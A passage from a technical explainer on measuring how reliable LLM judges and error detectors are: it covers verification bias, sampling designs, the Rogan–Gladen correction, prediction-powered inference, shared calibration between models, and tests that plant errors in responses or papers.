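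The correction also requires that only the verdict influences which responses people label. Doctors may have chosen patients for unrecorded reasons related to the disease. Using a method that allows for this, Arifin and Yusof estimate the scan's sensitivity at 71%, not 82%. Anyone validating a detector can avoid the problem by drawing responses at random within each group, but it returns if experts choose passed responses because they look suspicious.

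Ignoring the sampling weights can make a detector look much better than it is. In *RARE* (2026), a framework for testing document retrieval, people checked 120 rejections and 120 acceptances by a filter that rejects unsuitable material. They found that 69 of the rejected items and 8 of the accepted ones were unsuitable, which the paper counts as a recall (sensitivity) of 89.6%. That figure is correct only if the filter rejects half of all items. If it rejected one in five, the same labels would give a recall of about 68%.

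Finding no errors in a small sample of passed responses can also mislead. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source passages, reviewers examined 31 passed answers and found no missed errors. By the *rule of three*, when none are found in *n* cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, here about 10%. In the 1,000-response example, if 10% of the 840 passed responses contained errors, the detector would have missed 84 errors and caught 70, a sensitivity of about 45%.

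Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, checked both flagged and accepted claims. Their system uses one model to answer cardiology questions and another to check each claim against published guidelines. They audited all 606 flagged claims and found that slightly under half were real errors. A doctor then reviewed 100 accepted claims without knowing the verdicts. The estimated error rate among accepted claims was 3.2%, with an interval from 0.7% to 6.7%. The reviewed claims came from two groups, and pooling them without weights would have overstated the rate about threefold. Whether 3.2% is reassuring depends on how many claims the detector accepts. In the 1,000-response example, only 3.6% of passed responses are faulty, but they make up 30% of all the errors.

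Adding detectors doesn't remove verification bias if people still check only what at least one of them flags. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compared ways of finding relevant studies for a literature review. Reviewers checked only records that at least one workflow had flagged, and confirmed 316 as eligible. The results can show how many of those 316 each workflow missed, but not how many eligible records all of them missed.

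### Choosing which responses to label

The simplest choice is a random sample of all responses. The ordinary intervals apply to it without weights, and it also gives an estimate of the error rate. When errors are rare, however, most of the labels go to sound responses.

Dividing the responses into groups, or *strata*, and sampling each separately can help. An even split between flagged and passed responses measures precision well because it provides many flagged ones, but it measures sensitivity slightly worse than a random sample of the same size. By the variance formula above, 100 labels measure the example detector's sensitivity best when about 19 go to flagged responses and 81 to passed ones. A random sample would contain about 16 and 84.

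Doing better requires a way to tell which passed responses are most likely to be faulty. Suppose a second detector flags 140 of the 840 passed responses, and these contain 20 of the 30 missed errors. With 80 labels for the passed group, the best plan is to label about 30 of the flagged responses and 50 of the rest, then weight the results by group size. This reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from about 17 to 15, about as much as 30 extra labels would. The improvement is useful but modest, because the other ten errors are still hard to find among the remaining 700 responses.

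*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), a study of Pali-to-English translation, shows the same pattern in real data, although a panel of language models supplied its labels. The study ranked translations by risk and deliberately included many high-risk ones in a sample of 3,000. Major errors appeared in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest translations and 6.9% of the whole sample, but neither figure is the rate for the full collection. The ranking was good enough to guide the sampling, but reviewing the riskiest fifth of the collection would have caught only an estimated 40% of the major errors, far too few to justify leaving the low-risk translations unread.

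*Uncertainty-based sampling* applies this approach using a model's own confidence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assigns more human labels to strata whose average predicted probability is closer to 50%. This can save labels when confidence is informative. But if a detector confidently passes a faulty proof, a sample of only uncertain cases will miss that mistake. Every response should therefore have a known, nonzero chance of selection, so that the analysis can weight it correctly.

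*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a subset that resembles the whole collection. The judge and several other language models first score every response, which costs little. The researchers measure how well the judge agrees with the other models over the whole collection. They then draw 20 random subsets of the size their labelling budget allows and keep the one where that agreement is closest to its overall value. People label only that subset, and the judge's agreement with them becomes the estimate.

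Unell and colleagues tested Metric Match with five judges and 15 sets of human ratings, using 300 responses from each set and between 5 and 50 labels. On average, its estimates were 18.7% closer to the full-sample value than those from random subsets, and it needed 32.5% fewer labels for the same accuracy. Metric Match beat random selection in 83.8% of comparisons when errors were averaged over 40 trials, but did so in only 53.8% of single trials. The single-trial figure matters more to a team that will label only one subset. The advantage was greatest with very few labels, and at 50 labels the single-trial win rate was between 46.5% and 52.8%, depending on the measure of agreement.

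The method assumes that agreement between models predicts agreement with people. Unell and colleagues attribute its poor results on some datasets to this assumption failing. It could fail when all the models overlook the same errors, because their scores would not reveal those errors. The tests also concern correlations between ratings on scales such as 1 to 5, not sensitivity or specificity. Even a well-matched subset of 50 responses contains only about five errors when the error rate is 10%. Because the method doesn't choose its subset at random, the ordinary Wilson interval no longer has its stated coverage.

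### Tuning the prompt on other data

These calculations assume that the team did not use the labels to design the detector. Teams often try several prompts on the labelled sample, keep the one with the best score and report that score. Suppose ten prompts all have a true sensitivity of 70%, and a team tests each on the same ten errors. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, there would be an 80% chance that the best one caught at least nine. Real prompts tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but the selected prompt's score is still too high on average. A confidence interval around that score does not account for the selection.

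The remedy is to tune on one set of labels and validate on another, as is standard in machine learning. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely make this separation. Splitting a sample that contains only 20 errors leaves few in each set, so it makes sense to tune on a public benchmark or other easily obtained data and keep the expert labels for the final test. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for samples with fewer than 15 human labels. At an error rate of 10%, even 15 labelled responses would contain only one or two errors on average.

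Worked examples in a prompt are also part of the tuning. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) showed how much they can affect a judge's verdicts. The judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, compared answers to questions about videos with reference answers. Its prompt contained four examples with verdicts, and Ahmad and colleagues varied how many were acceptances. Each test used the same 200 answers, so only the prompt could change the verdicts. Two people labelled every answer, and another language model settled their disagreements. The table shows the results for one of the two datasets, converted so that a wrong answer is the positive case.

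| Examples accepted / rejected | Judge's acceptance rate | Human acceptance rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 / 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 56.5% | 54% | 63% |
| 2 / 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 56.5% | 62% | 68% |
| 3 / 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 24% | 94% |

With three acceptances among the examples, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 wrong answers. With three rejections, it did not become stricter to the same degree. The second dataset showed the same pattern. When the examples leaned towards acceptance, the judge accepted 83.0% of answers, while people accepted 63.5%. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tends to accept answers, so acceptances among the examples reinforce that tendency, while rejections first have to overcome it.

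This explanation is tentative because only one set of examples leaned each way, and the set with three acceptances also had a different mix of question types. The study tested one small judge, and larger ones may respond differently. Still, a 30-point shift from changing four examples is too large to ignore, and developers can easily cause it by choosing good answers as their examples.

The same study shows how picking the best result exaggerates an improvement. It tested adding a single example to the prompt, which both the answering model and the judge could see. The most favourable example appeared to raise measured accuracy by 16 points, but the average gain over five randomly drawn examples was 6 points and was not statistically significant.

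### What a large audit can add

A larger sample narrows the intervals but does not correct a misleading statistic. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, including several of the strongest models available in spring 2026, on three benchmarks in which a judge compares two answers. On MT-Bench, which records human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement with people was between 33.8 and 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, but its raw agreement was 84.9%. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better.

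Norman and colleagues attribute the gap on MT-Bench to agreement by chance, but chance can explain only part of it. People could prefer either answer or call a tie, and if these three outcomes were equally common, chance agreement would be one third. Correcting the raw agreement of 84.9% for chance then gives a kappa of 0.77, far above 0.511. The most likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while kappa apparently includes them. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all comparisons. Two statistics should cover the same responses if they are to be compared, and the 33-to-41-point gap should not serve as a standard discount on other agreement figures.

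The ranking of the judges also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench. Some of the movement could be chance, because JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, and the audit gives no confidence intervals. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 81.2% of those pairs, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 77% to 85%. Six other judges scored within that range. Llama's 66.4% is far below it, so sampling error alone can't explain its fall. The audit also switched off or restricted extended reasoning in the models that offer it, and those judges might do better with it fully on.

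Running a judge repeatedly is cheaper than collecting labels, but consistency is a poor measure of accuracy. Qwen 3 8B had the most stable verdicts on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs. But when Norman and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, its verdict changed on 19% of MT-Bench pairs and 37% of JudgeBench pairs.

Some reliability statistics hardly depend on the judge. One is KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a marking scheme vary together. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.5223 for verdicts by Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring errors. The 0.52 is therefore not evidence that the judge was unreliable, since a perfect judge would have scored about the same.

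## How can a few labels correct an error rate reported by an imperfect detector?

A detector's misses and false alarms predictably distort the share of responses it flags. Researchers can measure this distortion on a small labelled sample, then use algebra to remove it from the overall share. In the 1,000-response example, the corrected error rate is 10%, but 90 of the 160 flags are still false alarms, and the correction does not identify which ones. It is therefore useful for estimating how often a model goes wrong, but not for deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

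### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The correction starts from the relationship that Jain and colleagues fitted to their 14 judges. If *e* is the true error rate, the detector flags a share *f* = (1 − specificity) + *e* × J of all responses. Solving for *e* gives

*e* = (*f* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* applies it to language-model judges. The example detector flags 16% of responses, so the corrected rate is (0.16 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.06 / 0.60, or 10%.

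Without the correction, the flagged share overstates the error rate when errors are rare and understates it when they are common. For this detector, misses and false alarms cancel out at an error rate of 25%. In the paper's simulation of a judge with these rates, at all but a few error rates, an ordinary 95% interval around the flagged share almost never contained the true value.

The formula can also give a negative error rate, which is impossible. If the detector flagged only 8% of a batch, less than its usual false-alarm rate, the corrected error rate would be −3%. In practice, people report zero, but a negative result is a sign that the specificity estimate is wrong for this batch or that the batch is too small.

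Each of the three measured quantities brings its own sampling error. Let *N* be the number of responses that only the detector has read, *m*₀ the number of labelled sound responses and *m*₁ the number of labelled faulty ones. The variance of the corrected rate is then approximately

[*f*(1 − *f*)/*N* + (1 − *e*)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*₀ + *e*² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/*m*₁] / J².

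Running the detector on more responses shrinks the first term with little effort, but only more labels shrink the other two. The formula divides the variance by J² because the flagged share rises by only J points when the true error rate rises by one point. Estimating the true rate from the flagged share therefore means dividing by J, which multiplies every sampling error by 1/J. If the terms in the bracket are the same for both, a detector with a J of 0.2 gives nine times the variance of one with a J of 0.6.

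The paper's confidence interval uses this variance, calculated after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts behind sensitivity and specificity, and about two of each to the flagged count. The interval's centre is also shifted slightly, and its ends are cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose experts label 100 random responses and find 10 faulty. The detector caught 7 of those 10 and passed 81 of the other 90. If the detector then checks 1,000 more responses, the interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 22%.

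That is worse than ignoring the detector and using the 100 labels alone, which, with 10 errors among them, give a Wilson interval from about 6% to 17%. The Rogan–Gladen formula uses the labels only to measure sensitivity and specificity, and ignores the fact that one labelled response in ten was faulty. The paper calculates that, with unlimited verdicts and equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction beats plain counting only if both exceed about 85% when half the responses are faulty, or about 93% when one in ten is. None of the seven judges that the paper tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

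The number of labels needed depends heavily on the case. For an interval less than ten points wide, the example detector would need about 435 random labels even with unlimited verdicts, while counting errors directly would take about 140. The paper describes a case in which roughly 200 labels are enough. The judge in that case has the same sensitivity and specificity as the example detector but flags 70% of responses, which makes the corrected error rate exactly 100%. Half of the interval then lies above 100%, and cutting that half off makes the interval much shorter. But with 200 labels split evenly between faulty and sound responses, the paper's formula still gives a width of about 13 points, and the width falls below ten only with nearly 200 of each.

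The split matters too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests starting with about ten labels of each kind and then aiming for a ratio of faulty to sound responses of roughly

*f*/(1 − *f*) × √((1 − sensitivity)/(1 − specificity)).

For the example detector, the rule gives one faulty response for every three sound ones. An even split would need about 640 labels to match the precision of labelling 435 randomly chosen responses, because it uses too many labels to estimate sensitivity, which hardly affects the estimated error rate when errors are rare. Since nobody knows which responses are faulty before labelling them, the rule is most useful for drawing from an existing labelled collection. Using the detector's verdicts to find faulty responses would bring back verification bias.

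### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does use the error rate in the labelled sample. It takes the detector's average over many responses and adds a correction measured on the labelled ones:

PPI estimate = share flagged among the unlabelled + (share faulty among the labelled − share flagged among the labelled).

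The corrected error rate is the share of unlabelled responses the detector flags, plus the share of labelled responses that are faulty, minus the share of labelled responses the detector flags. If the detector flags 16% of the unlabelled responses and 13 of 100 labelled ones, but only 8 of those 100 are faulty, the estimate is 16% + (8% − 13%), or 11%. If people chose the labelled responses at random, the detector flags the same share of both groups on average, so the two flagged shares cancel out on average and leave the true error rate, however bad the detector is.

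PPI++ adds a weight λ that controls how much the verdicts count:

PPI++ estimate = share faulty among the labelled + λ × (share flagged among the unlabelled − share flagged among the labelled).

At λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and at λ = 0 it is a plain count of the labelled errors. With *n* labelled responses and *N* unlabelled ones, the weight that minimises the variance is

λ = *e*(1 − *e*) J / [*f*(1 − *f*)(1 + *n*/*N*)].

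For the example detector, with 100 labels and 1,000 unlabelled responses, λ is 0.37, so the estimate becomes 8% + 0.37 × (16% − 13%), or 9.1%. The estimate rises because the labelled sample contained slightly fewer flagged responses than usual, and so probably slightly fewer faulty ones. As J approaches zero, λ does too, and the method falls back on the labels instead of dividing by a tiny number.

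The table compares the methods for the example detector, using its true rates and the variance formulas above.

| Method, with 100 labels and 1,000 further verdicts | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.0 points | ±5.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.7 points | ±11.1 points |
| PPI | 3.6 points | ±7.1 points |
| PPI++ | 2.7 points | ±5.2 points |

Ordinary PPI does worse than the labels alone because the detector disagrees with the labels on 12% of responses, while only 10% are faulty. Measuring the correction is therefore harder than measuring the error rate itself. PPI++ does only slightly better.

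Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large random samples PPI has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the detector is perfect. They also proved that in such samples, when verdicts and labels are both yes or no, no regular estimator has a lower variance than PPI++ with the best weight. In their simulations with sensitivity and specificity both at 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

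They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They treated a random tenth of the votes, about 40 to 50 for each pair of models, as the labelled sample. On average, 90% intervals for Claude's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, 35 to 44 with PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. PPI++ did best of the three, but the labelled votes alone would give an interval of roughly 25 points by the ordinary formula, so the comparison doesn't show that the judges were worth using. The judges had a J between 0.14 and 0.46, too low to add much.

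### When the labels come from somewhere else

PPI's advantage depends on labelling a random sample of the material under study. Suppose the labels come from a benchmark in which half the responses are faulty. The example detector flags 40% of the benchmark, so PPI's correction is plus ten points and its estimate of the target's error rate is 26% instead of 10%. PPI++, using the weight that suits the benchmark, gives 35%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on how many responses are faulty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* found in simulation that only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased throughout when the true error rate was 50% in the target and ranged from 25% to 75% in the labelled data.

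The two papers favour different methods, but they don't contradict each other. Chen and colleagues assume that the labelled responses are a random subset, and leave other cases to future work. PPI++ is the better choice when a team has a random sample of the target material. Rogan–Gladen is for teams that have to reuse older labels, and it assumes that the detector catches the same share of errors and passes the same share of sound responses in both the older labelled material and the target material.

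The correction can fail badly if the detector's sensitivity and specificity differ between the labelled answers and the batch being corrected. They differ for Claude 3.5 Sonnet between the medical and scientific answers of Recchia and colleagues. If half of a batch of the scientific answers were faulty, correcting the share Claude flagged using the sensitivity and specificity measured on the medical answers would give an error rate of 146%.

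A more cautious approach is to assume only that the detector's rates lie within certain limits. If the example detector's sensitivity is between 60% and 80% and its specificity between 88% and 92%, a flagged share of 16% is compatible with any error rate from about 6% to 15%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* applies such limits to a judge's error rates through *constrained maximum likelihood*. This method finds the error rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, excluding values that the team considers impossible. It can also treat parts of the material separately if the judge performs unevenly across them. The limits need supporting evidence, because limits that are too narrow make the answer look more certain than it is.

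### Sharing one calibration between models

Teams often want to compare two models, and labelling responses from both doubles the work. The Rogan–Gladen correction seems to reduce that work, because a team could measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity on one model's responses and reuse them for every other model.

Suppose models A and B both have an error rate of 10%, but B writes in a style that the detector finds suspicious, so it wrongly flags 15% of B's sound responses instead of 10%. It then flags 20.5% of B's responses, and the correction measured on A turns this into an error rate of 17.5%. The raw flagged shares would have shown a false gap of 4.5 points, and the correction has widened it to 7.5. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, give the general formula. If the detector's rates on the new model differ from those in the calibration,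 the corrected error rate is off by

[*e* × (new sensitivity − old sensitivity) + (1 − *e*) × (old specificity − new specificity)] / J,

where J is the value from the calibration. More labels for model A do nothing to reduce this bias. They only make the interval around the wrong answer narrower.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that switching to PPI++ does not solve the problem. If the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, the gap between their flagged shares is J times the gap between their error rates. PPI++ must therefore use the weight λ = 1/J to recover the gap in error rates, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen formula. To remain stable, PPI++ needs labelled responses from each model.

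The paper simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by five points. The judge's J was 0.3 for the first model, and shared calibration became steadily more biased as the judge's J for the second model moved away from that value. When the two J values differed by 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed fairly stable.

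A test on real answers produced a comparison with the wrong sign. It used mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key provides the true accuracies. The table shows Gemma 3 12B's accuracy lead over Qwen 2.5 7B, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 points | +4.8 points |
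| Uncorrected verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval far from zero. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the estimate also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points. Giving each model its own Rogan–Gladen calibration removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but misestimated the size of the difference.

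Checking the judge's rates would have revealed a warning sign in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the interval for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, and the interval for the difference just included zero, yet the shared calibration still produced a clear gap between two nearly equal models. A small measured difference in J therefore doesn't guarantee that a shared calibration is reliable. The paper recommends reporting the difference with its interval, stating whether the models shared a calibration, and making weaker claims when the judge's J is low. Checking the difference requires some labels for every model, so sharing saves less labelling.

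### Judges whose errors depend on the agent

The problem can arise even if the judge cannot identify the model it is assessing. Ameur and colleagues studied *agents*, language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as browsing a website. The judge reads the record of those actions and decides whether the agent succeeded. If it is less reliable on long records, its average sensitivity and specificity will differ between agents that take many steps and agents that take few.

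In an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent records with expert labels, three judges passed between 84% and 88% of the successful records in the shortest third, but between 18% and 48% of those in the longest third. Length may not be the cause, since longer tasks may differ in other ways, but a single specificity (the share of successful records that a judge passes) would not describe either group.

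On a partly simulated benchmark, Ameur and colleagues gave the Rogan–Gladen correction the true average rates for the calibration data, so the labels introduced no sampling error. Its estimate of one agent's success rate was still off by 24.5 points, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 1.6% of the time, and it did not rank the four agents correctly in any of 250 runs. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority answer does not always fix this, because voting makes the judge more consistently wrong on the records it usually gets wrong.

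One could measure the judge's rates separately for each kind of record, but this requires many labels. Ameur and colleagues divided records into 48 groups by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 calibration labels, only 21% of the records to be assessed fell in groups with at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 4,800 labels, 80% did, but the average error was still 7.7 points.

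Labelling a random share of each agent's own records worked much better. When people checked 12% of the records, the average error in the same test was about 2 points. The method, *augmented inverse-probability weighting*, generalizes PPI. It predicts each outcome from the judge's verdict and other features of the record, then corrects the average prediction using the labelled records, giving more weight to records that were less likely to be selected. Because the team sets the selection probabilities, the estimate is unbiased even when the predictions are poor.

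Random audits can also mislead if people keep checking the interval and stop labelling once it looks decisive. In 200 simulated audits, with the interval recalculated after each of 3,000 records, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of audits. A *confidence sequence*, a wider interval designed for repeated checking, did so in 99.5%.

### How many labels can a detector save?

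With random labels and PPI++, the saving depends on ρ, the correlation between verdicts and labels. Arawjo gives the number of labels that *n* labelled responses are worth, out of *N* responses in total, as

*n* / (1 − ρ²(1 − *n*/*N*)).

The multiplier never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ²), no matter how many extra responses the detector processes. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ² = J² × *e*(1 − *e*) / [*f*(1 − *f*)], so this limit depends on the error rate as well as on J. The next table uses the example detector's sensitivity and specificity and assumes unlimited verdicts.

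| Error rate | ρ² | What 100 labels are worth | Labels needed for the precision of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 104 | 192 |
| 10% | 0.24 | 132 | 152 |
| 50% | 0.38 | 160 | 125 |

A detector therefore saves least where errors are rare.

Arawjo's software, evalstats, applies PPI++ to small evaluations. Based on simulations, he recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, where 100 labels give about the same precision as 150 would alone. He considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. For yes-or-no verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. The example detector has a ρ² of 0.24 at a 10% error rate, so it is barely worth using. Arawjo also recommends at least 30 random labels for each model or condition.

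Arawjo recommends correcting the results even when agreement between the judge and human labels is high. In one simulated setting with a kappa of 0.81, significance tests on uncorrected verdicts found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time. If the judge matches every human label in a small sample, prediction-powered inference (PPI) treats it as infallible, although 30 matching verdicts can't establish that. As a stopgap, he suggests adding two imaginary responses for each condition, one that the judge wrongly flags and one that it wrongly passes, and disclosing the addition.

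A team can use the same arithmetic to plan a study. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the judge assesses every response and people then label a random subset. The team first decides how many labels it would need without a judge, and the formula gives the number it needs with one. If it would need 200 without a judge and ρ² is 0.7, 65 human labels and 2,000 judge verdicts give the same precision. Even with unlimited verdicts, it would need at least 200 × (1 − 0.7) = 60 labels. With the example detector and 2,000 verdicts, it would still need about 156.

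When the judge is better on some kinds of response than on others, people can label fewer of the ones it judges well. In Kim's example, half of 1,000 responses have a ρ² of 0.8 and the other half 0.3. The most efficient design takes 33 labels from the first half and 61 from the second. The benefit over uniform sampling is small, at most 12.9% in the cases Kim examined and barely 2% when the two halves had a ρ² of 0.6 and 0.3. All these plans need an estimate of ρ² from a pilot study. If that estimate is too high, the main study will have too few labels.

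In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on the saving when a judge evaluates a new model that is at least as good as the judge. If the judge agrees with the human labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is correct, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels. The theorem covers yes-or-no labels and verdicts, random samples, and unbiased estimates that use only those labels and verdicts, not the content of the responses.

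This condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A program that never flags anything agrees with the labels as often as the model is correct, so the theorem applies to every detector that agrees with the labels no more often than such a program. The example detector meets the condition, with 88% agreement against 90%, as did typical judges in the study of comments on students' code by Jain and colleagues. Even a detector that caught all 100 errors in the 1,000-response example would meet it if it also raised 100 false alarms, and 100 labels used with that detector would be worth at most 180 used alone.

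Dorner and colleagues describe the condition in terms of ability. When a question has two possible answers and a judge grades a response by comparing it with its own answer, the judge's grades are correct exactly as often as its answers are. The theorem therefore applies whenever the model is at least as good as the judge at answering the questions. For other tasks, describing the condition this way assumes that judging a response is about as hard as producing one.

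The limit held in their experiments. On general-knowledge questions and on human preferences between chatbots, judges doubled the value of the labels only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The gain was often far less than twofold. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little, but the gain still did not exceed the limit when the model being judged was stronger than the judge.

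Better detectors can exceed this limit. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to four. Dorner and colleagues expect larger savings where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, or where there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Advanced proofs do not yet allow such large savings. With the sensitivity and specificity that Kong and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5, 100 labels would be worth at most 138 on a batch where half of the proofs are faulty. The smaller model they trained would raise that to 171, and proofs that are easier to judge might allow more.

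## What can be learned about a detector without new human labels?

A team with no new labels can still find many of a detector's weaknesses, but estimating how often the detector is wrong on real responses requires an assumption that only labels could check. The closest substitute for a new human label is a *planted error*, which is deliberately put into a sound response so that its presence and location are known.

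### Planting errors

When researchers plant errors in responses, the share that a detector flags estimates its sensitivity to errors of that kind. No expert has to search the responses for mistakes, though somebody should confirm that each change makes the response wrong. The changes also shouldn't leave accidental clues. For example, if researchers change a number in a calculation but not in the conclusion, a detector can detect the mismatch without working through the calculation.

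Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, using a list of 62 kinds of error that ranged from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims. His first set was so easy that general-purpose models caught nearly everything. To make later versions harder, he also deleted information, such as the explanation of how a study had calculated its main measure.

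GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, more than any other system, with a 95% Wilson interval from 61% to 79%. Reviewer3, a commercial reviewing service, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions. In one case, Litvak removed the authors' statements that they had registered their plans in advance and reported every measure, and no system flagged either omission. He spot-checked the planted errors but did not verify all 100 by hand, so a few may not be errors.

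GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most matched no planted error. The unmatched comments could be false alarms or could point to real flaws in the original papers, but Litvak did not check which. With reasoning switched off, the model made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors. The test does not penalise unmatched comments, so a system that objected to every sentence would do very well.

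In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested detectors on unaltered copies. They took 15 preprints in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, all newer than the models' training data, and made three altered copies of each. Each altered copy contained four errors: a wrong citation, a wrong number, a mathematical error and a general inconsistency. Across the three copies, each type appeared once in a subtle form, once in a clear form and once in a blatant form. In mathematics, a subtle error might flip the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one might give a formula impossible units. A language model proposed each edit, and a program checked it before accepting it. One paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so there were 357 errors in all.

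The table shows, for four of the twelve systems, the share of errors each caught in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which reads the cited papers and checks formulas and numbers with software. Claude Code is an agent that can run programs.

| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 46.7% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 82.2% | 70.6% |
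| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 72.7% | 61.3% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7% | 91.1% | 71.4% | 55.6% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% |

Planted errors are most useful for breaking sensitivity down like this. The table shows where each system is weak, and finding this out from a random sample of real responses would take far more labels. Detection rates also rose with severity for all the capable systems, and the three best caught between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

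The totals in the last column mean less, because the four error types are equally common only by design. Overall sensitivity is the average sensitivity across types, weighted by how common each type is. GPT-5.5 and Claude Code tie in the table. If 70% of real errors were numerical and the rest were evenly divided among the other types, Claude Code would catch 79% and GPT-5.5 72%. If 70% were general inconsistencies, Claude Code would catch 58% and GPT-5.5 68%. Planted errors can't show which mix is realistic. Litvak suggests counting the errors of each type that good systems find in unaltered papers, then scaling up each count according to how often the systems miss planted errors of that type. But someone would have to confirm that the reported errors are real, and the method can't estimate how common a type is if no system catches it.

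Even a detector's sensitivity to a single type of error may not carry over to another field. GPT-5.5 caught 18% of the citation errors in astrophysics and 58% of those in machine learning. Zubeldia and colleagues say this is partly because the models know the machine-learning literature better, and partly because more of the machine-learning errors could be caught with general knowledge of the field.

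Flags on the unaltered copies give some information about false alarms, but they don't measure specificity. The paper's "false-positive rate" is the share of flags on these copies that other models judged clearly false, and it was below 10% for most systems. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and only three of the 106 were judged false. If those judgements are right, the papers contained many real flaws and can't serve as examples of sound responses. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% judged false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Skepthical's own mathematics module checked these flags, which may have favoured Skepthical. Humans checked the results for only one paper, and only for whether the systems had detected its planted errors.

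### Planted errors against natural ones

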